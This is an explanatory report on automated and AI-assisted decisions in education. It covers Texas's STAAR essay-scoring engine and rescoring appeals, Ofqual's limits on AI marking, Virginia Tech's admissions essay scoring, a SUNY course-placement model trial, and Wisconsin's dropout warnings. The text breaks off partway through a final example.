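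Catching an error that the engine made confidently requires a second opinion on the answer. The random check provides one for about a tenth of answers, whereas a system that compares a person's mark with an AI's can provide one for all of them. In the example, a random tenth of the 750 unreviewed answers would contain about 10 of the 100 errors. The check therefore corrects few scores, but it lets the state estimate how many errors remain and notice if the engine is getting worse.

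The cut-off for low-confidence routing is a percentile, which fixes roughly how many answers people read, however many of the others the engine scores wrongly. If the engine became less accurate from one year to the next, it would still send about the same number for review.

### The rise in zero scores

Zeros rose sharply when the engine was first used, in December 2023. About 8 in 10 written answers on the English II test scored zero, according to the teachers' union Texas AFT, compared with roughly a quarter the previous spring, when people did all the scoring. The Texas Education Agency's *STAAR RLA Content Development Update* shows that in spring 2024, 40% of English I essays and 31% of English II essays scored zero, up from 25% in both a year earlier. The Dallas superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, told NBC DFW that 45% to 50% of her students were scoring zeros, depending on the grade.

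The agency blamed the new scoring rules. Before the redesign, only an unscorable answer got a zero, but now a weak essay can get one too. This helps explain why December 2023 was worse than December 2022, but not the rise between spring 2023 and spring 2024, because the new rules already applied in spring 2023. In its slides, the agency linked that rise to differences in difficulty between one year's essay question and the next.

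The agency also pointed out that most students who take the test in December are retaking it after a low score. That is plausible for the state as a whole. But some high-school students in the Lewisville district take the test for the first time in December, and the superintendent there also saw a drastic increase in zeros. She couldn't tell whether the question or the scoring engine had caused it.

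Spring 2024 offers a more direct test, because people and the engine scored the same random sample of essays. When scoring ideas, people gave a zero to 32% of English I essays and the engine gave a zero to 28%. In English II the figures were 23% and 21%, and the engine also gave fewer zeros than people in every other grade. This is strong evidence that the engine was not harsher than human readers that spring. The comparison excludes automatic zeros, which went to about 12% of English I essays and 9% of English II essays. Many of those essays were refusals or answers of a few words, and a person would have been unlikely to give them points.

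### Rescoring as an appeal

A student who thinks her score is wrong can have the answer rescored, always by a person. Rescoring can't lower the score. A parent can ask for a rescore, but district staff have to submit the request. The Texas Education Agency charges the district $50 a test if the score doesn't improve, and in *Reporting Events* it tells districts to include a purchase order number with the request.

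Requests for rescoring have grown quickly. The figures below come from the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) and KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026).

| Spring | Requests statewide | Raised | Sent by Dallas | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | – | over 4,600 answers | about 43% |
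| 2025 | about 21,600 | 28% by late July | 5,420 tests | 35% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | about 21% | over 5,100 tests | 34% |

Dallas counted answers in 2024, and a test has several, which probably explains how it could exceed the statewide total.

These percentages don't measure the engine's error rate. A failed request costs districts money, so they choose the tests whose scores look most likely to rise. A second reading also raises some scores by chance. Two people disagree on the score for an essay's ideas 31% to 40% of the time, so a fresh reader would give a higher score on perhaps 16% to 20% of essays even if the first reader had no bias. A similar share would get a lower score, but lower scores never take effect.

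The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to dismiss. Dallas sent in about 450 tests for rescoring, and 85% of the scores went up, nearly 40% of them by four points or more on the ten-point scale. Dallas could have got these results by carefully selecting which tests to send, even if only a small share of all essays were badly scored. But the first round of scoring still failed to catch gaps of four points.

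The engine had originally set 58% of the scores that the state raised in 2026, and people had set the other 42%. If the 2024 share still holds, the engine sets the final score on roughly 70% of answers, so human-scored answers were over-represented among the corrections. The routing gives people the hardest answers, so this doesn't show that they score worse than the engine.

Several school districts sued the state in 2024 over the automated scoring and lost in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore can show whether the engine and a human grader agreed, but not which was right. He also quoted Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its tests and testified for the state. Ho attributed the low scores to a real decline in achievement.

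State officials point out that rescoring changed fewer than 0.5% of all written reading answers in 2026. That figure isn't an error rate either, because nobody reread most of the other answers. The random sample is better evidence than either side's figure.

### Who can use the appeal, and when it arrives

Under state rules, a low STAAR score in grades 3 to 8 does not affect a student's grades or progress. In high school, students commonly meet one of the graduation requirements by earning a minimum score, though there are other ways to meet it. Schools also use the results to decide who needs remedial classes.

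Corrections arrive weeks after the school year ends. In 2026, high-school results came out on 10 June and became final in July, according to Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out* (2026). Yet the Texas Education Agency (2025) designates the first round of results for decisions about individual students. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, 22 of the 59 tests submitted for rescoring in 2025 came back with higher scores, and seven students who had believed they failed learned that they had passed. As a result, one of them could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team and another could fit in an advanced class.

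The principal, Ben Jones, doubted that parents at his school, most of them on low incomes, would risk $50 on a rescore. The district took that risk for them, but in 2026 just over 250 of the state's roughly 1,200 districts and charter networks requested any rescores. If the agency billed for every unsuccessful request, those districts and networks owed about $2.6 million in total.

Districts also have their own reasons for choosing which tests to have rescored. STAAR results count toward the A to F rating that the state gives each school and district, and repeated low ratings can lead to a state takeover. Northside, a district in San Antonio, used modelling to find schools where rescoring seemed worth requesting and sent in 60 tests from one of them, according to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026). Its neighbour North East sent none, after deciding that rescoring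 wouldn't improve scores or ratings. A district has little reason to spend $50 on an essay that was scored two points too low if the correction wouldn't change whether the student passes.

### Automatic rescoring and the end of STAAR

Since December 2025 the agency has automatically rescored essays, at no charge, when a student's total on the reading test is one point short of the next performance level. A 2025 law, House Bill 8, requires this from the 2027–28 school year. The rule applies however confident the engine is in its score, so it can catch errors that confidence routing misses, but only when the student is one point short. In Northside it affected 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8.

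A student two points short gets no automatic review, even though essay scores can be wrong by more than that. According to KSAT, officials from some districts said the free rescoring left them money to request more rescores, and one reported sending in tests from students who were two points short. The rule also doesn't cover students who are just above a cutoff because of a generous score, so it raises results overall as well as correcting them.

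In another round of corrections, in September 2026, about 27,200 students got extra credit after experts reviewed questions that ask for a typed number, word or phrase. The experts might now accept "ferst" for "first", for example. The agency said the engine had scored none of these answers, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026), so the corrections don't show how well it scores essays.

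House Bill 8 also replaces STAAR in 2027–28 with three shorter tests spread over the school year. The Region 4 Education Service Center's *February 2026 Accountability Updates* (2026), a set of slides for districts, lists test results as arriving within two business days. Human scorers could hardly read hundreds of thousands of essays that quickly. But students will write the essay for the end-of-year reading test between 1 and 15 April, which may give people time to score their share of the essays before students take the rest of the test.

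## Rules that keep a person as the marker

The Texas arrangement would break the rules for A levels and GCSEs in England, where AI can help with marking but can't determine a student's mark on its own. *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026), a working paper from the exam regulator Ofqual, restates this rule. Virginia Tech, a public university in the United States, has a similar limit for admissions essays. One person and one AI model score each essay, and a second person reads it if their scores are far apart. In both cases the software only produces marks, so it isn't an AI agent. Both rules depend on a person forming their own view of the work, but an AI's mark can influence that view.

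### What Ofqual forbids and what it allows

Exam boards in England must follow Ofqual's General Conditions, which require them to distinguish between students using criteria that assessors understand and apply accurately and consistently. A program might apply the criteria accurately and consistently, but it is less clear whether it can understand them. Joanna Williamson argues in the working paper that no current AI system exercises academic judgement. She distinguishes judgement, which involves deliberation, from "reckoning", which is closer to calculation. On this view, a program that gives a history essay 14 out of 20 has calculated a mark without considering whether the argument is sound.

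Ofqual's other reasons are the risks of bias, inaccuracy and poor transparency. Better software could reduce those risks but would still not satisfy a requirement for human judgement. Yet Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for AI-generated marks in high-stakes exams, given enough evidence and the right safeguards. The methods she recommends for weighing that evidence don't require a system to understand anything. If a board produced such evidence, Ofqual would have to change its rule or explain what human understanding adds to an accurate mark.

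Williamson writes that AI as a "sole or primary marker" would not comply, so the rule presumably also prevents a board from letting AI mark every script while people check a few. How much a person has to do is less clear. She asks, for example, whether experts who only monitor the statistics of machine-marked questions are reviewing the marks at all, and leaves the question to regulators.

Boards can still use AI to check human marking. A program can mark the same script as a person and, if the two marks differ widely, send the script to another marker. If one marker keeps disagreeing with the program, the board can give that marker more training. AI can also pick out unusual scripts and help to train new markers. These checks could be valuable in England because a second marker normally sees a script only if the board selects it for a quality check or someone queries the result.

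Ofqual (2024) first set out its approach to AI at ministers' request and published a new version on 16 July 2026. The new version's summary keeps the same five objectives (fairness, validity, security, public confidence and innovation), but economic growth is now more prominent. The business secretary has joined the ministers making the request, and the first of three aims is to "enable safe AI driven innovation and growth in the sector". The summary mentions no change to the marking rule.

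### Four kinds of marking system

Much of the evidence that AI can mark students' work comes from systems unlike those exam boards would most like to use. Williamson compares four kinds of system.

| System | How it produces a mark | Can experts trace the mark? | Same answer, same mark? | Where bias can come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based engine | Combines features that its designers chose, with weights fitted to human marks | Yes | Yes | Human marks |
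| Neural network trained on marked answers | Finds its own features in human-marked answers | No | Yes | Human marks |
| Fine-tuned language model | Adapts a general language model with further training on human-marked answers | No | Not necessarily | Human marks and the model's original training text |
| Prompted language model | Applies a mark scheme given in a prompt, perhaps with a few examples | No | Not necessarily | The model's original training text |

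In practical terms, a prompted language model would suit A levels and GCSEs best. Exam boards rarely reuse or pre-test their questions, so before the exam they have no marked answers for training another kind of system. Texas solved this problem by training its models on answers that people had scored that spring. A prompted model needs only the mark scheme, and one model could mark every subject.

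It is also the hardest to check. The company that owns the model may update it without notice, so two students with the same answer could get marks from different versions. Williamson cites an experiment in which Tate and colleagues lowered the randomness setting, expecting steadier marks. For some models and groups of students, the marks varied more, and the researchers couldn't say why.

Confidence routing is harder with these models too. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, but this measures how likely the word is to follow the previous ones, not how likely the mark is to be right. Asking the model how sure it is doesn't reliably solve the problem. Comparing its mark with a person's needs no measure of confidence, but somebody then has to mark every script.

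Schneider and colleagues recommend checking an automated marker's performance on the questions in each new exam, even if it did well on earlier exams. People would therefore have to mark a sample of answers to every new question before anyone could rely on the software, which the researchers admit would remove much of the benefit.

Handwriting is another source of error. Most students in these exams write on paper, so software has to transcribe their answers before AI can mark them. Transcription software based on language models tends to produce common words and may correct what looks like a mistake. A student who misspelt a word in a spelling test could get the mark anyway.

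### Why matching human marks isn't enough

Suppose longer history essays usually get higher marks because strong students have more to write. A program that mostly counted words would agree with human markers fairly often. That agreement would not show that the program can recognise good history, and the program would stop predicting marks well once students learned to pad their essays. Williamson quotes Dorsey and colleagues' warning that high correlations are possible "even when humans and machines focus on different features".

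Tests on ordinary scripts can miss such a weakness because few students have tried to exploit it. Lottridge and colleagues compared an older, feature-based engine with engines built on BERT, a language model from Google. The BERT engines were more likely to give undeserved marks to essays with shuffled words and to on-topic nonsense written in complex language.

Agreement with human markers is also a poor test if their marks are wrong, because a program that copied them perfectly would copy their prejudices. An AI can be unfair in other ways, as Johnson and Zhang found when they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score essays without any examples. The model was better at predicting a writer's ethnicity than the essay's score. The gap between its scores and human ones varied between groups, and the researchers couldn't determine which aspects of the essays were responsible.

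These studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may do better. But a better model would still need testing on the particular exam. Williamson concludes that current evidence doesn't support AI marking in high-stakes qualifications generally.

One objection to these rules is that they hold AI to a higher standard than people. Nobody can directly observe a human marker's reasoning either, and Zerilli and colleagues argue that people's decisions are not much more transparent than a neural network's. Williamson counters with Maclure's reply that the comparison wrongly treats people as isolated individuals. Courts have procedures that limit the effect of one judge's biases, and exam boards likewise train markers, align them to a common standard and monitor them during marking.

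I find the reply only partly convincing, since a board could put an AI through many of the same checks. The kind of error that remains may be a stronger reason for caution. According to Newton, whom Williamson cites, the public tolerates random error in marking more than bias, because exams exist partly to replace favouritism as a way of distributing opportunities. A board that used AI to reduce the number of wrong marks could still lose public confidence if the remaining errors fell mostly on one group of students.

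### Virginia Tech's one human reader

When Virginia Tech (2025) announced the new system, it reported that a record 57,622 people had applied for first-year places in autumn 2025, 10.2% more than the year before. They were competing for about 7,000 places. Each applicant submits four short essays, and the university has about 200 people to read them, according to *After mass AI college-cheating freakout* (Gecker, 2025).

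Until that year, two people scored each essay on a 12-point scale. If their scores differed by more than four points, a third person read it. The university has now replaced one of the two people with an AI model, and a second person reads the essay if the human and AI scores differ by more than two points.

Suppose a person gives an essay 9. If the AI gives it 7, nobody else reads it, but if the AI gives it 6, a second person does. Under the old system, two people could give the same essay 9 and 5 without triggering another reading.

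The AI's job is to "confirm, not replace" the human score, according to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025). This suggests that the reader's score stands when the two scores are close. The university's announcement and FAQs don't explain how it sets the final score after a second person reads the essay. Admissions staff make all the decisions about whom to admit.

Virginia Tech researchers spent three years developing the system with a large language model, which they trained on past applicants' essays and the scoring criteria. Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment at the university, said in an interview carried by *College Admissions News* that they had been able to show it was as effective as a real person only in the most recent year. The university says the model was rigorously tested for accuracy and fairness, but it published no test results with the announcement.

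The benefits reported from the first cycle are about speed. Espinoza told Gecker that the system would save at least 8,000 hours and allow decisions in late January, a month earlier than usual. Midway through the cycle, *AI чете есета, подпомага за подбора на студенти в САЩ* (Dnes.bg) reported that the system had saved about 8,000 hours so far. Because the two figures match, the second may be the original estimate rather than a measurement.

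The estimate is easy to reproduce. Four essays from each of 57,622 applicants make about 230,000 essays, and a person takes about two minutes to read one, so removing one reading of each saves about 7,700 hours. But this leaves out any change in the number of extra readings, which the lower threshold could increase. The university also moved its early application deadline from 15 November to 1 November, so the earlier deadline, rather than AI, may account for up to two weeks of the month that early applicants gained.

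These figures don't show whether the scores improved. To show that, the university would need to publish how often the AI and the reader disagreed, which score the second reader supported, and whether disagreements were more common for some groups of applicants. CNN's *As students rely on AI in college applications, admissions offices scramble to keep up* (November 2026) still described Virginia Tech as testing AI.

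### What routing by disagreement can catch

When a human reader and the AI give an essay different scores, a second person reads it. This catches errors that only one of the first two markers makes, such as a tired reader giving a 4 to a good essay that the AI gives a 9. Unlike confidence routing, it can catch errors the AI makes with high confidence, as long as the first reader scores the essay correctly.

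Comparing a human reader's score with an AI's can't reveal an error that both make. Suppose that in 1,000 essays the reader is badly wrong about 100 and the AI about 150. If the errors are unrelated, both will be badly wrong on only about 15 essays. But the AI learned to score from essays that people had scored, so it may have learned to make some of the same mistakes. In the worst case, the AI makes the same error on all 100 essays that the reader gets wrong, and the comparison reveals none of the reader's errors.

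This is likely to happen with unusual essays. Meredith Broussard, a New York University professor who studies the ethics of AI, quoted by Dnes.bg, argues that AI scoring rewards predictability, the opposite of what we want from students' writing. Virginia Tech's rule gives some protection, because if a reader scores an unusual essay high and the AI scores it low, another person is brought in. But if the reader and the AI both give it 5, no one else reads it. Under the old system, a second person would always have read it and might have given it 9.

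Every applicant used to have two chances to find a person who understood an unusual essay, and most now presumably have one. The old system didn't guarantee that either reader would understand such an essay, because two people can share blind spots too.

Besides checking whether an AI's scores agree with people's ratings, researchers can check whether the scores predict something else that matters. The psychologist Louis Hickman and other researchers did this in *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (2023). People rated 3,131 application essays for seven personal qualities, and the researchers trained language models to reproduce those ratings. They then applied the models to a national sample of 309,594 applicants. The scores helped predict who would graduate within six years.

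This is better evidence than agreement alone, though it comes from a different system and doesn't show that any one applicant's score is right. Another limitation is that the applicants wrote their essays well before ChatGPT existed, because the researchers needed six years of records after each application.

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill used AI to rate the grammar and style of application essays, and received many complaints after the student newspaper reported this in January 2025. It has since dropped the automatic scores. According to CNN, the university told the newspaper that the ratings had become less useful because so many applicants were using AI writing tools. A human reader would not have helped much, because a person, like an AI, can judge an essay to be well written when the applicant didn't write it.

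### A reader who sees the AI's score first

Suppose a reader would have given an essay 9, but the screen already shows the AI's score of 5. She may decide that 9 is too generous and give it 7. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it is one way automation bias can affect marking. The essay loses two points and its second human reading, because the gap between the two scores has fallen from four points to two.

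If $h$ is the score the reader would give on her own, $a$ is the AI's score, and she moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards it, the gap that the university sees is

$$|a - h'| = (1-\lambda)\,|a - h|$$

where $h'$ is the score she enters. With a threshold of two points, a second person reads the essay only if the original gap was more than $2/(1-\lambda)$. A reader who moves a third of the way raises the effective threshold to three points. One who moves halfway raises it to four, which was the threshold before Virginia Tech lowered it.

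The university could mistake this for success, because human and AI scores would agree more often and fewer essays would need a second reader, just as would happen with a more accurate AI.

The university could tell the two apart by showing the AI's score to a random half of its readers and hiding it from the others until they had entered their own. If readers' scores differed from the AI's by an average of 2 points when they couldn't see its score and 1.4 when they could, seeing it would have moved them about 30% of the way towards the AI. A sample of essays that experts had already scored would show whether this made the readers more or less accurate. Anchoring on a good AI could improve a poor reader's scores, but it would still make her less likely to catch the AI's mistakes.

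Virginia Tech doesn't say in its FAQs whether readers can see the AI's score before they enter their own. Dnes.bg reports that the person and the AI score each essay at the same time, which suggests that they score independently but doesn't confirm it.

Hiding the AI's score may not be enough to keep markers independent over a whole season. Williamson suggests that a large enough discrepancy between a marker and the AI could flag the marker for further training. That is sensible if the marker is careless, but a good marker who gets a warning whenever she differs from the AI will soon learn how it marks, and may start to mark that way even without seeing its marks in advance. To avoid this, a board could have an experienced examiner mark the disputed scripts without seeing either mark, and send the marker for training only if the examiner agrees with the AI.

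### Where the savings come from

Williamson also compares ways to combine AI with human marking. She sees "no efficiency gain" in having a person review every AI mark, and a risk of anchoring or uncritical review. A careful reviewer has to read the whole script and decide what it deserves, which is the same work as marking it. Review saves time only when the reviewer does less than that, and the reviewer is then more likely to miss the AI's errors. Having the AI and a person mark separately avoids anchoring, but the person still has to mark every script.

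Whether separate marking saves any reading depends on how many people used to read each script. The table shows the number of readings for 1,000 essays. It assumes that the AI and the reader disagree enough to need another person on 15% of essays, and that two people used to disagree that much on 5%. Both rates are invented.

| Arrangement | Readings by people |
|---|---|
| One human marker, as is usual in England | 1,000 |
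| One human marker in England, with a separate AI mark | 1,150 |
| Two human readers, as at Virginia Tech before 2025 | 2,050 |
| One human reader and the AI, as at Virginia Tech now | 1,150 |

The same arrangement adds 15% to an English exam board's work because the AI would be an extra check on scripts that usually get none. It cuts Virginia Tech's work by 44% because the AI replaces a check by a person. With these rates, Virginia Tech would save about 6,900 hours instead of 7,700. Ofqual's rule therefore makes AI more useful for improving marking than for making it cheaper, at least where boards already use only one marker.

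Boards could save far more by letting AI mark most scripts and sending only the doubtful ones to people, as Texas does. Williamson objects that students would then face slightly different standards, depending on whether a person or a program marked their work. And if someone checking a random sample of the AI's marks finds a wrong one that nobody can explain, the board may need people to re-mark every script, perhaps with only a week until results day.

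Cheaper marking could also weaken the human check. Many examiners are teachers who mark for a few weeks a year and take what they learn back to their classrooms. If AI replaced most of them, fewer people would know the standard well enough to notice when the software was wrong. Williamson suggests training could replace some of this experience, but she doubts schools would keep paying for it once boards no longer needed the markers.

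### When the AI prepares what the reader sees

Some universities use AI before staff review an application but leave every decision to people. Syracuse University in New York announced in November 2026 that AI would "conduct the first review" of applicants' transcripts, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Syracuse University adds AI review to undergraduate admissions*. The software converts grades to a common scale, gathers information about the applicant's school and attaches a short summary to the application. Admissions staff, who can ask the AI questions about an applicant's file, still review every application and make every decision.

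Routing by disagreement can't protect an applicant here because there aren't two scores to compare. Suppose the summary omits the fact that her school offered no advanced maths. The reader sees that she didn't take advanced maths, with no sign on the screen that anything is missing. He could find out from the full file, but the university expects the software to speed up decisions, which it will do only if staff rely on its work at least some of the time.

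Summaries can also help applicants. Gecker reports that Stony Brook University, also in New York, has tested tools that summarise essays and recommendation letters and highlight circumstances such as an illness or a parent's death. A reader who spends two minutes on an essay might otherwise miss these circumstances. To test the summaries for omissions, the university could have some staff read the full file first, note what mattered, and then compare their notes with the AI's summary.

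The California Institute of Technology uses AI to collect new evidence instead of condensing existing material. Applicants who submit a research project upload it to a chatbot, which interviews them about it on video, and faculty then review the recording. The AI's choice of questions still influences the result, but faculty can see the questions and answers, so they can discount a bad question.

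## Course placement and dropout warnings

Many community colleges in the United States admit anyone who has finished high school. Their most important decision about each new student is whether to put them in a college-level or a remedial course in maths and English. Remedial courses cost tuition but don't count towards a degree. In a trial at seven colleges in New York State, a predictive model made this decision for about half of the students. In Wisconsin, another predictive model estimated which children might not finish high school on time, and their schools decided how to respond. Neither model is an AI agent, because each can only turn a student's record into a number or a label.

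### How the colleges' model placed students

Before the trial, the colleges relied on a placement test, usually ACCUPLACER, a computer test from the College Board. Students who scored above a cutoff went into the college-level course, and the rest went into a remedial one. This decision was already automatic, and it rested on weak evidence. *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez, 2024) found that test scores explained roughly 10% of the variation in who passed college-level maths, and less than 1% in English. High-school grades typically explained another 10% in each subject.

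The researchers built a separate model for each college and subject. They took the records of earlier students who had gone straight into the college-level course, and agreed with college staff that success meant a grade of C or better. A regression on those records then set the weight of each piece of information:

$$\hat{Y} = a_0 + a_1 \times \text{high-school average} + a_2 \times \text{test score} + \dots$$

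Here $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted chance of success. Depending on the college, the other terms included years since high school and type of diploma. The model didn't use race or sex. It was simple partly because the colleges' placement software could do little more than basic arithmetic and students expected a result as soon as they finished the test.

Suppose a college predicts students' chances of success in English using a constant of −0.55 and weights of 0.013 for high-school average and 0.002 for test score. Leila has an average of 82 and a test score of 50, so her predicted chance is −0.55 + 0.013 × 82 + 0.002 × 50, or 62%. Tom has an average of 68 and a test score of 70, which gives him a 47% chance. If the college used only the test, with a cut score of 60, it would place Tom in the college-level course and Leila in the remedial one. If it used the model and required a 55% chance of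 success, it would reverse those placements. With a 45% requirement, it would place both students in the college-level course.

Faculty chose that minimum. The researchers gave them spreadsheets that forecast the results of each option, like this hypothetical one for English:

| Minimum chance of success | Share placed in the college-level course | Share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|
| None (existing test) | 40% | 60% |
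| 45% | 75% | 60% |
| 55% | 60% | 65% |
| 65% | 20% | 70% |

When students need at least a 45% predicted chance of passing to enter the course, the forecast pass rate is 60%, because most of those who qualify are well above the minimum. Faculty chose minimums that would keep pass rates where they had been. Because the model predicted who would pass better than the test did, using it could usually allow more students into the course at the same pass rate.

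### Results of the trial

The trial covered 12,526 students who took placement tests between 2016 and 2018. A computer randomly assigned each of them to the test or the model, and neither the students nor their teachers knew which had made the decision. These are the results for the first term:

| Outcome | Test group | Change with the model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in college-level maths | 37.6% | +6.6 |
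| Enrolled in it | 28.0% | +2.6 |
| Passed it | 15.5% | +1.9 |
| Placed in college-level English | 49.2% | +32.2 |
| Enrolled in it | 47.1% | +13.6 |
| Passed it | 29.2% | +7.0 |

Enrolment rose less than placement, perhaps because students could take other college-level courses first and leave maths or English for later.

Across all college-level courses, students in the model's group passed 63% of the credits they attempted, against 64% in the test group. The model's group attempted 1.1 fewer remedial credits, from an average of 3.5. They also earned about 0.6 more college credits, but that estimate is uncertain and may be partly due to chance. Students whom the colleges placed in both subjects had a larger and clearer gain of 1.3 credits.

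More students can fail a course even when its pass rate stays the same. For every 100 students, about 14 more enrolled in college-level English in the first term and 7 more passed it, so about 7 more took it and didn't pass. Whether the attempt was worthwhile for them depends on how they would have done after a remedial course.

The cases where the two systems disagreed are the best test of which one sorts students better, and the researchers knew where each system would have placed every student. In college-level maths, the first-term pass rate was 61% among students whom only the model would have placed there and 44% among those whom only the test would have. In English, the rates were 63% and 50%. The model therefore selected students who were more likely to pass, rather than just lowering the entry standard.

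The gains varied between groups:

| Group | College-level maths, test group | Change (points) | College-level English, test group | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40.0% | +10.7 | 54.0% | +29.7 |
| Hispanic | 41.8% | +3.6 | 50.5% | +30.9 |
| Black | 28.7% | +5.4 | 37.4% | +38.5 |
| Men | 42.6% | +1.3 | 49.3% | +31.8 |
| Women | 33.6% | +14.0 | 49.1% | +33.5 |
| Received a Pell grant (lower income) | 33.1% | +5.6 | 48.0% | +28.9 |
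| No Pell grant | 41.1% | +7.8 | 50.0% | +35.1 |

With this many comparisons, some differences will arise by chance. After allowing for that, Bergman and colleagues still found that women gained more than men in maths, Black students gained more than White students in English, and Hispanic students gained less than White students in maths. Pass rates stayed about the same in every group.

At one college the researchers could also compare Black and White students who were equally likely to pass. Under the test, the Black students were 15 to 19 percentage points less likely to get into college-level maths. The model cut this gap to 6 or 7 points. In English it cut the gap from 21 points to almost nothing, possibly because it let nearly everyone there into the college-level course.

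### The students whom the model moved down

A more accurate model also places some students lower. In the half of the trial that used the model, 3,136 students got a higher English placement than the test would have given them, and 367 got a lower one. In maths, 988 got a higher placement and 491 got a lower one.

Kopko and Daniels (2023) followed these students for four and a half years in *The Long-Term Effects of Multiple Measures Assessment at SUNY Community Colleges*, a brief for CAPR, a research centre that studies college readiness. Students the model moved up were about 9 percentage points more likely to complete college-level maths or English than similar students in the test group, and students it moved down were 5 to 6 points less likely. So a wrong placement at the start can still matter years later, even though a student can in principle take the remedial course and then move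 up.

Kopko and Daniels attribute the benefits mainly to letting more students into college-level courses, and doubt that accuracy contributed much. The model may still have been better than the test at predicting who would pass. It correctly identified Tom and others like him as less likely to succeed. But nearly half of the students like him whom the test let into the college-level course passed in the first term, and placement in the remedial course left such students worse off.

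The colleges used the model to predict who would pass, but it might have been more useful to predict who would gain from a remedial course. Bergman and colleagues also used the trial to estimate this, by looking at students whom the two systems would have placed differently, since chance had decided which course those students got. By their estimate, only 10% of students would earn more credits if they started in remedial maths, and 6% in remedial English. In maths, those 10% had better high-school grades and much better algebra scores than the rest. The estimates are exploratory, but if they are right, a college that sends its weakest students to remedial maths is mostly sending students who would not earn more credits by starting there.

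The faculty's goal of holding the pass rate steady made this worse. It keeps the course looking the same from year to year, but it also keeps out students who have a 40% chance of passing and would be better off trying. A more accurate model can't fix a badly chosen goal, as was also the case with England's exam grades in 2020.

Giving each student the higher of the two placements would have protected the students who moved down, because the model could then only raise a placement. Texas has a similar rule for essays, under which rescoring can't lower a score. CAPR also describes a "decision band", in which students above a certain range on one measure go into the college-level course, students below it go into the remedial one, and the college looks at further evidence only for those in between. A band limits how many placements the extra evidence can change, but unlike the higher-of-two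 rule, it can still keep a student with a low test score and excellent grades out of the college-level course.

The benefits lasted longer in English than in maths. *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment* (Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan, 2023) found that more students in the model's group had completed college-level English in all nine terms tracked. In maths, the gain in completion disappeared after the first term, even though enrolment stayed higher. The model changed who got into which course but made little or no difference to gaps in outcomes between groups of students.

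### Letting the model decide under the colleges' rules

This is strong evidence that a model can decide individual placements better than a test can, because the researchers randomly assigned students to real placement decisions by the model and measured the outcomes. Reviewers for the US education department found that an earlier report on the trial met their standards without reservations (What Works Clearinghouse, *Who Should Take College-Level Courses?*, 2021).

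Past records alone could not have established this. They showed how students did in college-level courses only if the test had let them in, so the model's predictions for everyone else were guesses. Bergman and colleagues used trial data from one college to measure how much this matters. For English, a model fitted only to students whom the test would have admitted had an average squared error of 0.39, compared with 0.23 for one fitted without that restriction. Predicting a 50% chance for every student would have given 0.25. In maths the restriction made almost no difference. A college that wants to copy the approach would therefore be wise to run its own trial, at least in English.

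People still made the choices that needed judgement. They decided what counted as success and how likely it had to be, and they could see the likely consequences before the model placed anyone. Ofqual's staff had also tested their formula on earlier results, but they could not try it on some students and compare them with others before it set everyone's grades.

The trial compared the model with another automatic rule, not with a counsellor who had talked to the student, so it can't show that a model should replace a counsellor. It also didn't test what would happen if a counsellor could override the model.

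Cost is unlikely to keep colleges from using the model. Setting up and running it cost the colleges about $140 more per student than the test did, partly because staff had to type in grades from high-school transcripts. Students saved an average of $150 by taking fewer remedial courses.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) began in 2012. It gave each middle-school student a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of graduating within four years of starting high school. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction, which ran it, explained that a score of 60 meant that 60% of earlier students with similar data had graduated on time. The model used more than 40 facts about the student and the school, including test scores, attendance, suspensions, family income, race and sex.

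Twice a year, Wisconsin schools got a list that marked each student green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk of dropping out, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). Counsellors mainly used the list to decide which new 9th-graders to look at first. The state education department recommended starting with the students marked red but didn't require it, so the system had very little autonomy.

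*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the warnings with the graduation outcomes of about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of students with a green label graduated on time, compared with 83% with a yellow label and just under 70% with a red label. The model was good at ranking students by risk, but most students with a red label still graduated.

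The scores were too pessimistic, and more so for White students. Among students with an actual 80% chance of graduating, the typical score was about 35 for White students and about 60 for non-White students. Both scores would get a red label, but a counsellor who started with the lowest scores would reach the White student first. Perdomo and colleagues couldn't tell whether this had widened the gap in graduation rates.

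### Did a red label help students graduate?

Comparing students with red and green labels can't answer this, because the students with red labels were at higher risk to begin with. Perdomo and colleagues instead compared students just on either side of the line between red and yellow. The department had set a threshold of 78.5 and a margin of error that was about 3 points for almost everyone. A student got a red label if her score plus the margin was below the threshold, which in practice meant a score below about 75.5. Students with scores of 75.4 and 75.6 are practically the same except for the label, so if more of those with the red label graduate, the label has probably helped. This method is called a regression discontinuity design, and it estimates

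$$\tau = E\left[\,Y(\text{red}) - Y(\text{yellow}) \mid \text{score} + \text{margin} = 78.5\,\right]$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the student graduates on time and 0 if not. The estimate was a gain of 4.8 percentage points. But only 1,888 students were close enough to the line to count, so the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of nearly 12. When the researchers included students up to twice as far from the line, the estimate fell to 2.4 points. The effect of a yellow label instead of a green one was smaller and just as uncertain.

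So the warnings may have helped quite a lot, or not at all. This comparison also can't detect a benefit to students far from the line, such as those with a score of 30, or to students with yellow labels whom a counsellor helped as much as those with red ones. The researchers therefore ran a second test and found no sign that the warnings had changed who graduated. But that test relied on the model varying almost randomly from year to year, and it may not have.

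### An accurate warning that changes nothing

Suppose a high school has 200 new students and a model that correctly predicts which ten will leave without a diploma. The counsellor sends each of their families a letter about the importance of school, but the letters have no effect and all ten students leave.

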